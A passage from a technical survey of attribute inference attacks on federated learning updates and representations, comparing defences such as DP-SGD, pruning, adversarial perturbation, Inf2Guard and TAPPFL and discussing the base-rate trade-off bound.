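Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues studied adaptive attackers on real gradients. They first measured how much an attacker can infer without a defence. A client computes a gradient on 16 records that share the sensitive attribute. The attacker has 1,000 labelled records from the same population, simulates such batches and trains a random forest on their gradients. An attacker who sees several rounds trains a new classifier for each round and combines their probabilities.

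The table gives the AUC of this multi-round attack and the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label that the shared model learns to predict.

| Dataset | Task | Sensitive attribute | Correlation with task | AUC of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income records) | Income above $50,000 | Gender | −0.20 | 0.992 |
| Health (patient records) | Mortality index above zero | Gender | −0.11 | 0.829 |
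| CREMA-D (acted speech) | Emotion | Gender | −0.01 | 0.897 |
| CelebA (faces) | Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| UTKFace (faces) | Age group | Ethnicity | −0.18 | 0.917 |

The attack worked well even on CREMA-D, where gender and emotion were practically uncorrelated. Li and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the gradients themselves, not from a link between the attribute and the task. They had removed gender from the model's input for Adult and Health, but leaving it in made little difference. The lower score on Health probably reflects a third gender category, "unknown", which covers 19% of the patients and has no relation to their other data.

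Larger batches made the attack more successful, because averaging records that share an attribute cancels out their other differences. On Adult, the attacker needed only 100 labelled records to reach an AUC of 0.92. Individual rounds revealed less as training went on and the gradients shrank.

Two harder attacks also worked to some extent. In one, the attacker estimated what share of a batch of 128 records had the attribute, choosing among six ranges. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.95. In the other, the attacker tried to tell which of five people had supplied the data. The AUC was 0.89 for faces and 0.68 for speech.

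Li and colleagues simplified the training by updating the model centrally and computing the client's gradients separately, so their experiments resemble federated SGD more than federated averaging with many local steps.

### Five defences against static and adaptive attackers

They then tested five defences:

- Pruning sets the smallest 99% of the gradient's entries to zero.
- SignSGD sends only the sign of each entry.
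- Adversarial perturbation is a directed perturbation. The client trains a neural network on public data to infer the attribute from gradients, then takes five sign steps of 0.002 that increase the network's error. No entry may change by more than 0.005 in total.
- A variational information bottleneck adds a random layer to the shared model and penalises it for passing on information about the input.
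- Differentially private training (DP-SGD) clips each record's gradient to length 2 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The static attacker trained on clean gradients. The adaptive attacker applied the defence to the simulated gradients first and trained on the results.

On Adult, the attacker's advantage was 0.9363 without a defence. Pruning, SignSGD and adversarial perturbation each reduced the static attacker's advantage to zero, but they were ineffective against the adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacker's advantage was 0.7841 with pruning and 1.00 with adversarial perturbation, which made the attack easier. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 68% of the time in these tests, so these advantages correspond to success rates of 98% without a defence, 93% with pruning and 100% with adversarial perturbation.

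The information bottleneck performed about the same against both attackers, but it didn't protect well against either. Only DP-SGD brought the adaptive attacker's advantage close to zero.

Li and colleagues also ran each defence with several settings and compared the attacker's advantage with the accuracy of the income model. SignSGD looked almost ideal against the static attacker, since it removed the advantage without harming the model. Only DP-SGD gave meaningful protection against the adaptive attacker, and it made the income model less accurate.

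Unsurprisingly, pruning and SignSGD fail. They discard most of the numerical detail in a gradient, but an attribute with two values is only one bit of information, which thousands of signs can easily encode.

### A stronger attack on noisy gradients

DP-SGD did well partly because the attack was weak. The attacker had shortened the gradient by keeping only the largest entry in each block of three. Li and colleagues instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces the gradient to 50 weighted sums that capture most of its variation.

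| Nominal ε | How the attacker shortens the gradient | AUC | Success rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.90 | Largest entry in each block | 0.300 | 57.3% | 0.0001 |
| 96.90 | PCA | 0.983 | 94.4% | 0.8239 |
| 6.46 | PCA | 0.701 | 70.0% | 0.0598 |

With the same noise, the advantage rose from almost nothing to 0.8239, probably because independent noise partly cancels in a weighted sum, whereas the largest entry in a block is often the one with the most noise. The first attack's AUC of 0.300 should also have been a warning, because it means the attack ranked the two genders mostly in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.700.

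Li and colleagues needed 15 times as much noise to bring the PCA attacker's advantage down to 0.0598. Even then, the AUC was 0.701, so the gradients still contained information about gender.

The values of ε come from the textbook formula for the Gaussian mechanism, whose proof requires ε to be below 1. An exact calculation for one step gives about 280 instead of 96.90, and about 6 instead of 6.46. These values apply to a single record, but all 16 records in a batch share the same gender, so a guarantee for one record is little evidence of protection against this attack. The protection at ε = 6.46 depends on how large the noise is compared with the effect of gender on the whole batch.

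### Mutual information and Fano's inequality

Li and colleagues explain these results with mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty. If a is the attribute and g̃ the update that the client sends,

$$I(a;\tilde g) = H(a) - H(a \mid \tilde g)$$

where H(a) is the uncertainty about the attribute beforehand, and H(a | g̃) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the update. An attribute with two equally common values has an uncertainty of 1 bit. In the example at the start of this section, the score contains 0.49 bits of information about gender without the defence and 0.91 bits with it.

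Altering an update can't add information about the attribute unless the alteration depends on the attribute. Pruning, SignSGD and random noise depend only on the update, so they either remove information or leave it in a form that a static attacker can't read. A directed perturbation also depends on the true attribute, so it could add information and make the attack more successful. Li and colleagues add that the perturbation is deterministic, so an adaptive attacker can learn to recognise its pattern.

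Fano's inequality turns mutual information into a limit on every possible attacker. If the attribute has m values and the attacker is wrong with probability $p_e$, then

$$H(a \mid \tilde g) \le H_2(p_e) + p_e \log_2 (m-1)$$

Here $H_2(p_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. It is never more than 1 bit, so

$$p_e \ge \frac{H(a) - I(a;\tilde g) - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

If an update contains 0.5 bits about an attribute with four equally common values, any attacker is wrong at least 32% of the time. The simplified formula cannot be used for an attribute with two values, because its denominator is zero, but the first inequality still applies. If the update contains 0.49 bits about such an attribute, the inequality limits the attacker's success rate to 89%, compared with the 84% that the best rule achieves.

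It is hard to show that the mutual information is small. An attack classifier that succeeds proves that the update contains information, but misleading a fixed classifier is only weak evidence of protection, because a better classifier might succeed.

Gaussian noise, by contrast, limits the information an update contains, whatever the attacker does. If a client clips its whole update to C and adds noise of standard deviation zC, the update contains at most about 0.72/z² bits about anything. With z = 3, this is 0.08 bits, so an attacker choosing between two equally common values is right at most about 67% of the time in one round. With z = 0.75, the limit is 1.28 bits, which is more than the attribute contains, so the limit doesn't guarantee any protection.

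Mutual information is also an average, so it can be small even if a few people are fully exposed. Differential privacy has a simple general rule for combining privacy losses over several rounds, but there is no such rule for mutual information.

### Auditing the loss for a single attribute

To study the worst case, Li and colleagues estimated how much DP-SGD reveals about one attribute of one record. Their audit of per-attribute differential privacy works like this:

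1. The auditor constructs an artificial record whose gradient changes as much as possible when one attribute changes.
2. A coin toss decides whether that attribute keeps its value or gets another one.
3. DP-SGD computes the record's gradient, clips it and adds noise.
4. The auditor, who knows the rest of the record, measures how far the noisy gradient is from the gradient for the original value, and guesses whether the attribute changed.
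5. After many repetitions, the auditor calculates an estimate of ε from the error rates:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left(\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right)$$

FPR is the share of unchanged records that the auditor calls changed, and FNR is the share of changed records that the auditor calls unchanged. If both are 1%, the estimate is 4.6.

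Records in the Adult dataset have 14 attributes. Across the settings that Li and colleagues tried, the estimated privacy loss for one attribute was smaller than the nominal ε divided by 14, by a factor of 1.14 to 1.86. They take this as support for accepting a large ε when the aim is only to prevent attribute inference.

An audit gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss, and this one probably underestimates it. The auditor measured the update's distance to one gradient, and that distance depends on the noise in every parameter. For an attribute with two values, an auditor could compute both possible gradients and measure only the update's position along the line between them, which would remove most of the noise.

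The number of trials also limits how large the estimate can be. If each estimate used 5,000 trials, as in the first test of the method, the formula can hardly give more than ln 2,500, or 7.8. The estimate for the setting with the ratio of 1.86 was about 7.4, close to this limit, so its larger gap may be an artefact. The audit also covers only one record and one training step, whereas a client's records often share an attribute and are used in many rounds.

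### How far the result applies to RecUP-FL

Li and colleagues did not test RecUP-FL, and Cui and colleagues tested it only against static attackers. However, the adversarial perturbation that failed is very similar to RecUP-FL. Both methods take repeated sign steps that increase the error of a classifier for the true attribute, and both limit how far each parameter can move.

Li and colleagues trained one classifier per round, while RecUP-FL draws at random from its stored substitute classifiers, which makes the exact perturbation harder to predict. But every substitute pushes the update away from the client's true attribute, so updates from men and women should still change in systematically different ways. An adaptive attacker could probably learn this difference, though only a test could confirm it.

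RecUP-FL's results also contain a sign of this weakness. One attacker correctly inferred race from income updates only about 30% of the time. If race has two values in that test, an attacker who reversed every answer would be right about 70% of the time, although always guessing the more common value might be more accurate still.

The attacker would need the substitutes, or similar ones, to imitate the defence. Every client that hides the attribute stores them, so an attacker who joins as a client could copy them. In many systems, the server's operator also supplies the clients' software. It is therefore reasonable to assume the attacker knows the defence.

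Some researchers doubt that attacks on machine learning are as dangerous as laboratory results suggest. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that inferring a general property of a training set usually reveals little about any individual in it, but makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data comes from one or a few people, such as health measurements on a phone. A property of the dataset is then a property of the phone's owner. This is also when a user would want to choose which attributes to hide.

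### Drawing the target at random

A defence can keep its perturbation from revealing the attribute by choosing the direction without using the true value. AttriGuard, Jia and Gong's defence for app ratings, draws its target city at random and never has access to where the user has lived.

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard against four attackers that adapt to it:

- One trained a neural network on ratings that AttriGuard had altered.
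- One used defensive distillation, a training method meant to make a network less sensitive to small changes.
- One classified 100 random points close to the user's ratings and took a majority vote.
- One tried to remove the changes by replacing the table of ratings with an approximation built from a limited number of underlying patterns.

Without a defence, these attackers guessed the city correctly 27 to 40% of the time. The attacker trained on altered ratings did almost no better than an ordinary neural network. The attacker that tried to remove the changes withstood the defence longest, but as the number of changes grew, its accuracy also fell towards the 10% achieved by always guessing the most common city.

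The result for the first attacker is encouraging, because the same strategy defeated the adversarial perturbation in Li and colleagues' experiments. The data and tasks differ, so the random target may not be the only reason for the different outcome. Jia and Gong attribute their result to a known weakness of training on altered examples, which often fails when the alterations are computed in several steps.

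Random targets still leave some trace of the true value. If a user allows only a few changes, AttriGuard has to favour targets that need few. The city that the classifier already predicts needs none, so AttriGuard releases unaltered ratings more often than it would without the limit.

The smallest possible change can also reveal that a change was made. In the example with scores, suppose the defence draws "woman" or "man" at random and, if the score is on the wrong side of zero, moves it just past zero. Nearly all scores very close to zero have then been altered. An attacker who reverses the answer for those scores and keeps it for the rest is right 84% of the time, the same as without a defence. With thousands of ratings, the attacker would need a good copy of the defender's classifier to exploit this. Jia and Gong acknowledge that an attacker who detects the changes might do better, and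 leave a systematic study to future work.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Another approach lets the attacker adapt while the defence is still learning. Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inf2Guard*, trained an encoder, a network that converts each record into a list of numbers called a representation. Two other networks train alongside it. One tries to infer private information u from the representation, and the other uses the representation to predict the task's label y. The encoder f aims to make the first network fail and the second succeed:

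$$\max_f \Big( \lambda \min_{\Psi} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\Psi(u \mid f(x))\big] + (1-\lambda) \max_{\Omega} \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\Omega(y \mid f(x))\big] \Big)$$

Here $q_\Psi$ and $q_\Omega$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the true answers, and λ sets the balance between privacy and the task. The attacking network keeps training as the encoder changes, so the encoder can't succeed merely by defeating an outdated classifier. After training, the encoder processes each record without receiving its attribute as a separate input, so the representation can't contain more information about the attribute than the record did.

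In one test, the attacker tried to infer the share of women in a group of records from the average of their representations. Noorbakhsh and colleagues fixed the encoder, then trained a new attacker on its output. The table compares Inf2Guard at λ = 0.75 with a version that adds differentially private noise to the representations. Each cell gives task accuracy, then attack accuracy.

| Dataset | No defence | Inf2Guard | Noise on representations | Random guessing by attacker |
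|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 85%, 68% | 76%, 34% | 52%, 34% | 25% |
| RSNA (X-rays) | 83%, 52% | 80%, 19% | 57%, 19% | 14% |
| CelebA | 91%, 50% | 89%, 11% | 66%, 11% | 9% |

Inf2Guard was much more accurate than added noise at the same level of attack success. Unlike the directed perturbations in Li and colleagues' tests, it withstood an attacker who trained on its output. But that attacker used the same kind of network as the one Inf2Guard was trained against, so the test doesn't rule out a stronger attack of another kind. Noorbakhsh and colleagues note that their theory covers the average risk, while differential privacy covers the worst case. An encoder trained against several types of attack at once would protect less well against each.

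Inf2Guard's attacker receives representations and can't inspect the encoder, whereas a federated server receives model updates and knows the shared model's parameters. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) mentions a method from the same year that brings representation learning to federated clients and has guarantees against attribute inference.

FedAU2, the defence for recommender systems, resisted fairly well in a federated setting when the attacker trained on altered embeddings. Like RecUP-FL, it uses the true attribute, but it stops altering the embedding once its continually retrained classifier predicts that attribute incorrectly. In the example with scores, this would be like stopping near a shift of 1, where the two groups overlap, instead of continuing to 3.

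### Random noise and other recent tests

Adding noise to selected parameters can't make the attribute easier to infer if neither the noise nor the choice of parameters depends on the client's data. The noise that Tian and colleagues used to hide a transmitter's position remained effective against an attacker trained on noisy updates. Their adaptive version divides the noise according to the client's update, and they didn't test separately whether an attacker can learn something from that division.

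Bai and colleagues also tested noise that cancels between clients against an adaptive attacker. They ran four membership attacks on the coalition's averaged model, where the noise cancels, and only SeqMIA did better than before. Averaging also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it weakened the attacks when there was no defence.

In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu and Yao (2025) compared several rules for choosing which gradient entries to encrypt, using two image networks and the language models BERT and GPT-2. Encrypting the largest entries was generally effective against attacks that search for an input with a matching gradient. But no rule was best against every attack, so an attacker who knows a client's rule can choose the attack that works best against it.

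### Soteria and misleading evaluations

A defence can look strong until someone designs an attack for it. Soteria did very well in its original tests, but according to Noorbakhsh and colleagues, a later attack based on Bayesian learning broke it, along with other defences that prune gradients or train on specially altered images. In principle, an attacker can leave out the one layer that Soteria alters and reconstruct the image from the others. Ren and Zhang also write that many defences against reconstruction struggle with adaptive attacks.

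The same pattern appears outside federated learning. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined how researchers test defences that have no formal guarantee. They found that researchers often report averages that overlook the most vulnerable records, use weak attacks, and don't compare the defence with a practical version of differential privacy. If a defence fully exposes 1% of people and perfectly protects everyone else, a membership attack is still right only 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

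Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr retested five defences against membership inference, using attacks adapted to each one and measuring the risk for the most vulnerable records. The original evaluations had underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten. None of the five could compete with DP-SGD carefully tuned for high accuracy.

That version of DP-SGD used so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, so the evidence that it protects privacy also comes from failed attacks. An attacker who knows about the noise can't subtract it, because it is random and independent of the data. But a better attack may average it out, as the PCA attacker did at a nominal ε of 96.90.

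## Can a sensitive attribute be hidden without harming the task?

Of the defences that Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues tested, only one hid gender from an adaptive attacker, and it also made the income model less accurate. A better defence might reduce that loss, but only up to a point, because men in the census data have high incomes more often than women do, so anything that predicts income well also gives some evidence about gender.

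### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turned this observation into a theorem about the representations from which a classifier makes its predictions. Suppose the task has a yes-or-no label and the attribute splits people into groups 0 and 1. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is "yes". Let $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ be the classifier's error rates in the two groups, and $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ the distributions of their representations. Then

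$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1| - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0, Z_1)$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how well anyone could tell the groups apart. It is 0 if the groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap.

The proof is short. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the shares of each group for which the classifier predicts "yes". By the triangle inequality,

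$$|p_0 - p_1| \le |p_0 - q_0| + |q_0 - q_1| + |q_1 - p_1|$$

The predicted share in a group differs from the true share by at most the classifier's error rate in that group, so the first term is at most $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and the last at most $\mathrm{Err}_1$. The classifier's predictions depend only on the representation, so the middle term is at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0, Z_1)$. Rearranging gives the bound.

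In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. If a representation contains no information about gender, a classifier that uses it must have error rates for men and women that sum to at least 19.7%, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. The overall error can be lower, because the bound counts both groups equally and men make up 67% of the data. A classifier that was right about every man and wrongly predicted a high income for 19.7% of women would meet the bound with an overall error of 6.4%.

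A little leakage is enough to remove the limit. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, measure privacy by the best attacker's advantage, which is how much more often that attacker guesses "woman" for women than for men. This equals $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. With as many men as women, an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.20, which reduces the bound for Adult to zero. Zhao and colleagues also proved a looser version of the trade-off. If a representation hides gender completely, their bound implies only that the error rates on Adult sum to at least 0.022.

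Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off with a setup much like Inf2Guard's. They trained an income classifier against a second network, which was trained to predict gender from the classifier's last hidden layer.

| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap between men and women in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
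| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Even without a defence, the error rates summed to more than 0.197, because income is hard to predict from census answers. The theorem therefore didn't require any further loss of accuracy. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while a weight of 50 lowered it by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap only slightly more. The last column covers only the predictions, so an attacker who reads the hidden layer might still infer gender fairly well.

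### What the bound leaves out

If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero, but hiding the attribute may still reduce accuracy on the task. A network may use the same features for the task and the attribute, and an attribute can leak even when it is almost uncorrelated with the task, as gender did in emotional speech.

The bound also doesn't account for what the attacker already knows. To hide gender from someone who knows a person's income, the representation must have the same distribution for men and women with the same income. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, when base rates differ, a representation can do this and also have the same distribution for men and women overall only if it contains no information about the label, which here is income. Each gender's overall distribution is a mixture of the high-income and low-income distributions, in proportions of 31 to 69 for men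 and 11 to 89 for women. If those two distributions are the same for both genders, the mixtures can match only if the high-income and low-income distributions are also identical to each other, and then the representation can't be used to tell high incomes from low ones.

Fairness researchers can avoid the base-rate bound by requiring equal error rates in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor meets this requirement even when base rates differ. Equal error rates don't help with privacy, however, because a perfect prediction of income is still evidence about gender. In the Adult data, learning that someone earns more than $50,000 raises the probability that the person is a man from 67% to 85%.

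### Hiding a client's attribute or removing it from the model

In federated learning, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates and doesn't have to predict anything from a single one. From the sum, the model can learn a correlation that no single update reveals.

Suppose a million clients, half of them women, have the same income rates by gender as in the Adult data. Each client codes gender as +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, codes income as +1 for high and −1 for low, and multiplies the two. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 and sends the result. An attacker who knows a client's income can use the sign of this number to guess the client's gender correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But without noise, the average of all million numbers would equal the difference between men's and women's high-income rates, 0.197, and the noise in that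 average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The server can therefore estimate the link between gender and income quite precisely.

Hiding a client's attribute from whoever sees its update affects accuracy differently from removing the attribute from the model. Hiding it requires enough noise on the update, but that noise can average out over more clients, and the base-rate bound doesn't limit the resulting model's accuracy. Removing it means that the model's predictions or internal representations no longer depend on the attribute, and the bound then applies however many clients take part. The bound also applies when the server receives a representation of each person, as in some recommender systems, and uses it to predict something about that person.

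### TAPPFL

Arroyo Arevalo, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Agnostic Privacy-Preserving Representation Learning for Federated Learning Against Attribute Inference Attacks*, designed a federated method for learning representations that hide a chosen attribute. With their method, TAPPFL, clients jointly train a feature extractor f that converts a record x into a representation r = f(x), without knowing what task r will later serve. If u is the sensitive attribute, the two objectives are

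$$\min_f\, I(r;u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_f\, I(x;r \mid u)$$

where I is mutual information. The first asks for a representation that contains little information about the attribute. The second asks for one that preserves as much as possible of what the record contains beyond the attribute. A weight λ on the first objective and 1 − λ on the second set the balance.

Mutual information is usually infeasible to compute exactly for data with many dimensions, so each client trains two helper networks. One is an attacker like Inf2Guard's, which is trained to predict u from r. The other is trained to distinguish a record's own representation from that of a different record, which is easier when r retains more information about the record. The helpers stay on the device, and the server averages only the extractors.

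The privacy guarantee depends on H, the uncertainty about u that remains after an attacker has seen r, in bits:

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le 1 - \frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)}$$

This is a weak limit. If r contains no information about an attribute with two equally common values, H is 1 and the formula allows a success rate of 81%, although no attacker could do better than 50%. A client also has to estimate H from the error of its own attack network, and if that network is poor, the estimate will be too high. The proof applies only to attributes with two values, yet one experiment hides marital status, which has seven. The guarantee also covers only the representations, but clients upload changes to the extractor as well, and these depend on the true attribute.

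The trade-off theorem for TAPPFL has almost the same form as the base-rate bound:

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1| - 2RC_L \cdot \text{advantage}$$

Here R is the greatest length of a representation r, and $C_L$ limits how fast the task classifier's output can change with r. For any classifier that sometimes answers "yes" and sometimes "no", $2RC_L$ is at least 1, so this bound is never stronger than Zhao and Gordon's.

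The experiments used 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 20 rounds. Each cell in the table shows task accuracy, then attack accuracy, in per cent.

| λ | CIFAR-10, hiding whether the image shows an animal | Loans, hiding race | Adult, hiding gender | Adult, hiding marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89, 74 | 98, 74 | 82.5, 70 | 82.5, 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 88, 64 | 93, 72 | 75, 55 | 80, 27.5 |
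| 0.5 | 76, 60 | 88, 70 | 75, 55 | 80, 25 |
| 0.75 | 67, 56 | 84, 63 | 72.5, 55 | 72.5, 24.3 |
| 1 | 58, 52 | 82, 57 | 70, 52.5 | 70, 17.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the reported attack accuracy of 64% at λ = 0.25 greatly understates the leak. This setting lowers attack accuracy by ten points and task accuracy by only one, but the task is to name one of ten classes, and the class determines whether the image shows an animal. An attacker could run the task classifier on r and check whether the predicted class is an animal. This would succeed at least as often as the classifier does, which is 88% of the time. Six of the ten classes are animals, so if r completely hid the attribute, no classifier could name the right class for more than 60% of the images.

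The Adult result for gender is no better. At the income rates in Zhao and Gordon's data, always predicting "low income" is right about 75% of the time. Unless Arroyo Arevalo and colleagues rebalanced the incomes, their model at λ = 0.25 was no more accurate than that. Hiding marital status worked better. At λ = 0.25, the attack lost ten points while income prediction lost only 2.5.

On the loan data, Arroyo Arevalo and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which Song and Shmatikov had designed to recover censored attributes from representations. At 84% task accuracy, the stronger attack had a success rate of 73%, compared with 63% for the ordinary attack. This was almost as high as the ordinary attack's 74% when λ was 0. After they increased the protection until the ordinary attack reached only 57%, the stronger attack reached 60%. According to the table, task accuracy fell from 98% when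 λ was 0 to 82% at this level of protection.

TAPPFL was much more accurate on CIFAR-10 than Gaussian noise, Laplace noise or pruning when all four methods held the attack to the same success rate. This isn't strong evidence, because the attack misses most of the leak. Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion better with a comparison of nine methods on Adult and on face photographs. They found that training against an attribute classifier gave the best trade-off, while differentially private noise either obscured both the task and the attribute or left both largely visible.

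*Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, a later paper by an overlapping group of researchers, adds a third objective to the original two. This objective keeps the representation informative when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the record, and the paper proves that such robustness conflicts with attribute privacy. The method is not federated, and it assumes that the attacker can't access the extractor. A server running TAPPFL has the extractor because it averages the clients' versions.

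### Proxies

Deleting a sensitive field from the data rarely hides it, because other fields can serve as proxies. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a shopper who shares past purchases but not their age, which the purchases may reveal. A defence trained against an attribute classifier can protect against proxies, because the classifier learns to use whatever the update or representation contains. But obscuring the proxies reduces accuracy if the task needs them. Listing each proxy as a separate attribute has another drawback, because each added attribute weakened the protection of the others in the RecUP-FL tests.

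No such training accounts for an attacker who already knows a proxy for the sensitive attribute. Suppose 90% of nurses are women, 90% of engineers are men, and the two professions are equally large. Suppose also that a representation shows only whether a person's gender is typical of their profession. Because 90% of women and 90% of men are in the profession typical of their gender, the representation by itself reveals nothing about gender. But an attacker who knows a person's profession can guess their gender correctly 90% of the time, and every time if they also have the representation. Zhao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker has no other information about the person.

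### Is attribute inference only imputation?

The attacker who achieves 90% from the profession alone is using imputation, a standard statistical method for filling in missing survey answers. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined how much access to a trained model helps an attacker beyond imputation. They compared attacks that query the model to a neural network that predicts the missing attribute from a person's other attributes, without access to the model.

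On census data, the best attack guessed race correctly 83% of the time and the imputation network 82%. Always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time. Two attacks that ignore how common each race is were right only 6% of the time. The attacks inferred attributes about equally well whether or not a person's records were in the training data, so most of what they revealed was about the population rather than the individuals who had contributed data.

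The result changed when the attacker could inspect the model's neurons and knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans found the neurons most correlated with Hispanic ethnicity in a model trained on Texas hospital records, and used them to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the percentage of those patients who were Hispanic.

| Records the attacker has from the same population | Imputation | Attack that queries the model | Attack that inspects the neurons |
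|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

When the attacker had only 50 records, inspecting the model doubled the share of correct picks, because the model had learned population statistics that the attacker lacked. When the attacker had 5,000 records, inspecting the model made almost no difference. A federated server can inspect the shared model in the same way.

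Neither differentially private training nor removing the most vulnerable records prevented these inferences. Differential privacy limits what the server learns from one person's participation, but it isn't designed to stop inferences based on everyone else's data. In the example with a million clients, leaving out one client typically changes the average by only about ten millionths. The server still learns the same link between income and gender, and can apply it to that client or to someone who never took part.

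Some researchers don't consider it a privacy problem to infer a sensitive attribute from population statistics, since the purpose of statistics is to learn about populations. Jayaraman and Evans do consider it one when the attacker couldn't have obtained the statistics without the model. Preventing the inference would mean removing the correlation from the model, and the base-rate bound applies to that removal.

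Attacks on individual updates, by contrast, exploit information from the person's own data, and a defence can reduce that leak. The update classifiers in earlier sections inferred attributes that the task label barely predicts, without any other facts about the client.

### Measuring the overlap

How much a defence harms the task by hiding an attribute in updates depends on how much the parameters that carry the attribute overlap with those the task needs. Comparing parameters one by one can overstate the harm, however. Suppose an attribute shifts two parameters by the same amount, while the task's loss depends only on the difference between them. Both parameters carry the attribute and matter to the task, but a client can add the same random number to each, which obscures the attribute and leaves the difference unchanged.

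It is therefore better to compare directions. Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that together contain the information about the attribute, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the task's loss. A natural measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j^{\top} H v_j}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}$$

For small noise, this is the expected rise in loss from noise in those directions alone, divided by the rise from equally strong noise on every parameter. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the overlap lies between 0 and 1. A designer could estimate it as follows:

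1. Simulate updates from public data for pairs of clients that have the same task labels but different values of the attribute. Matching the labels excludes what the labels alone would reveal.
2. Find the directions in which the paired updates differ, and add more until a newly trained attacker who sees only the remaining directions does no better than guessing.
3. Add noise to the shared model in those directions, then to all parameters, and compare the rise in the task's loss.
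4. Repeat this at several stages of training, because the leak changes as the model learns.

Mo and colleagues' scores for layers, and Jayaraman and Evans's search for correlated neurons, are partial versions of the second step. The third step tests whether the task can tolerate noise in the places the second step identifies. With an overlap of 0.01, selective noise would raise the loss a hundredth as much as uniform noise of the same strength. With an overlap near 1, selective noise would have almost no advantage, as in the allocation formula when leakage and curvature coincide. Uniform noise would then be the better choice because it can also provide a formal guarantee.
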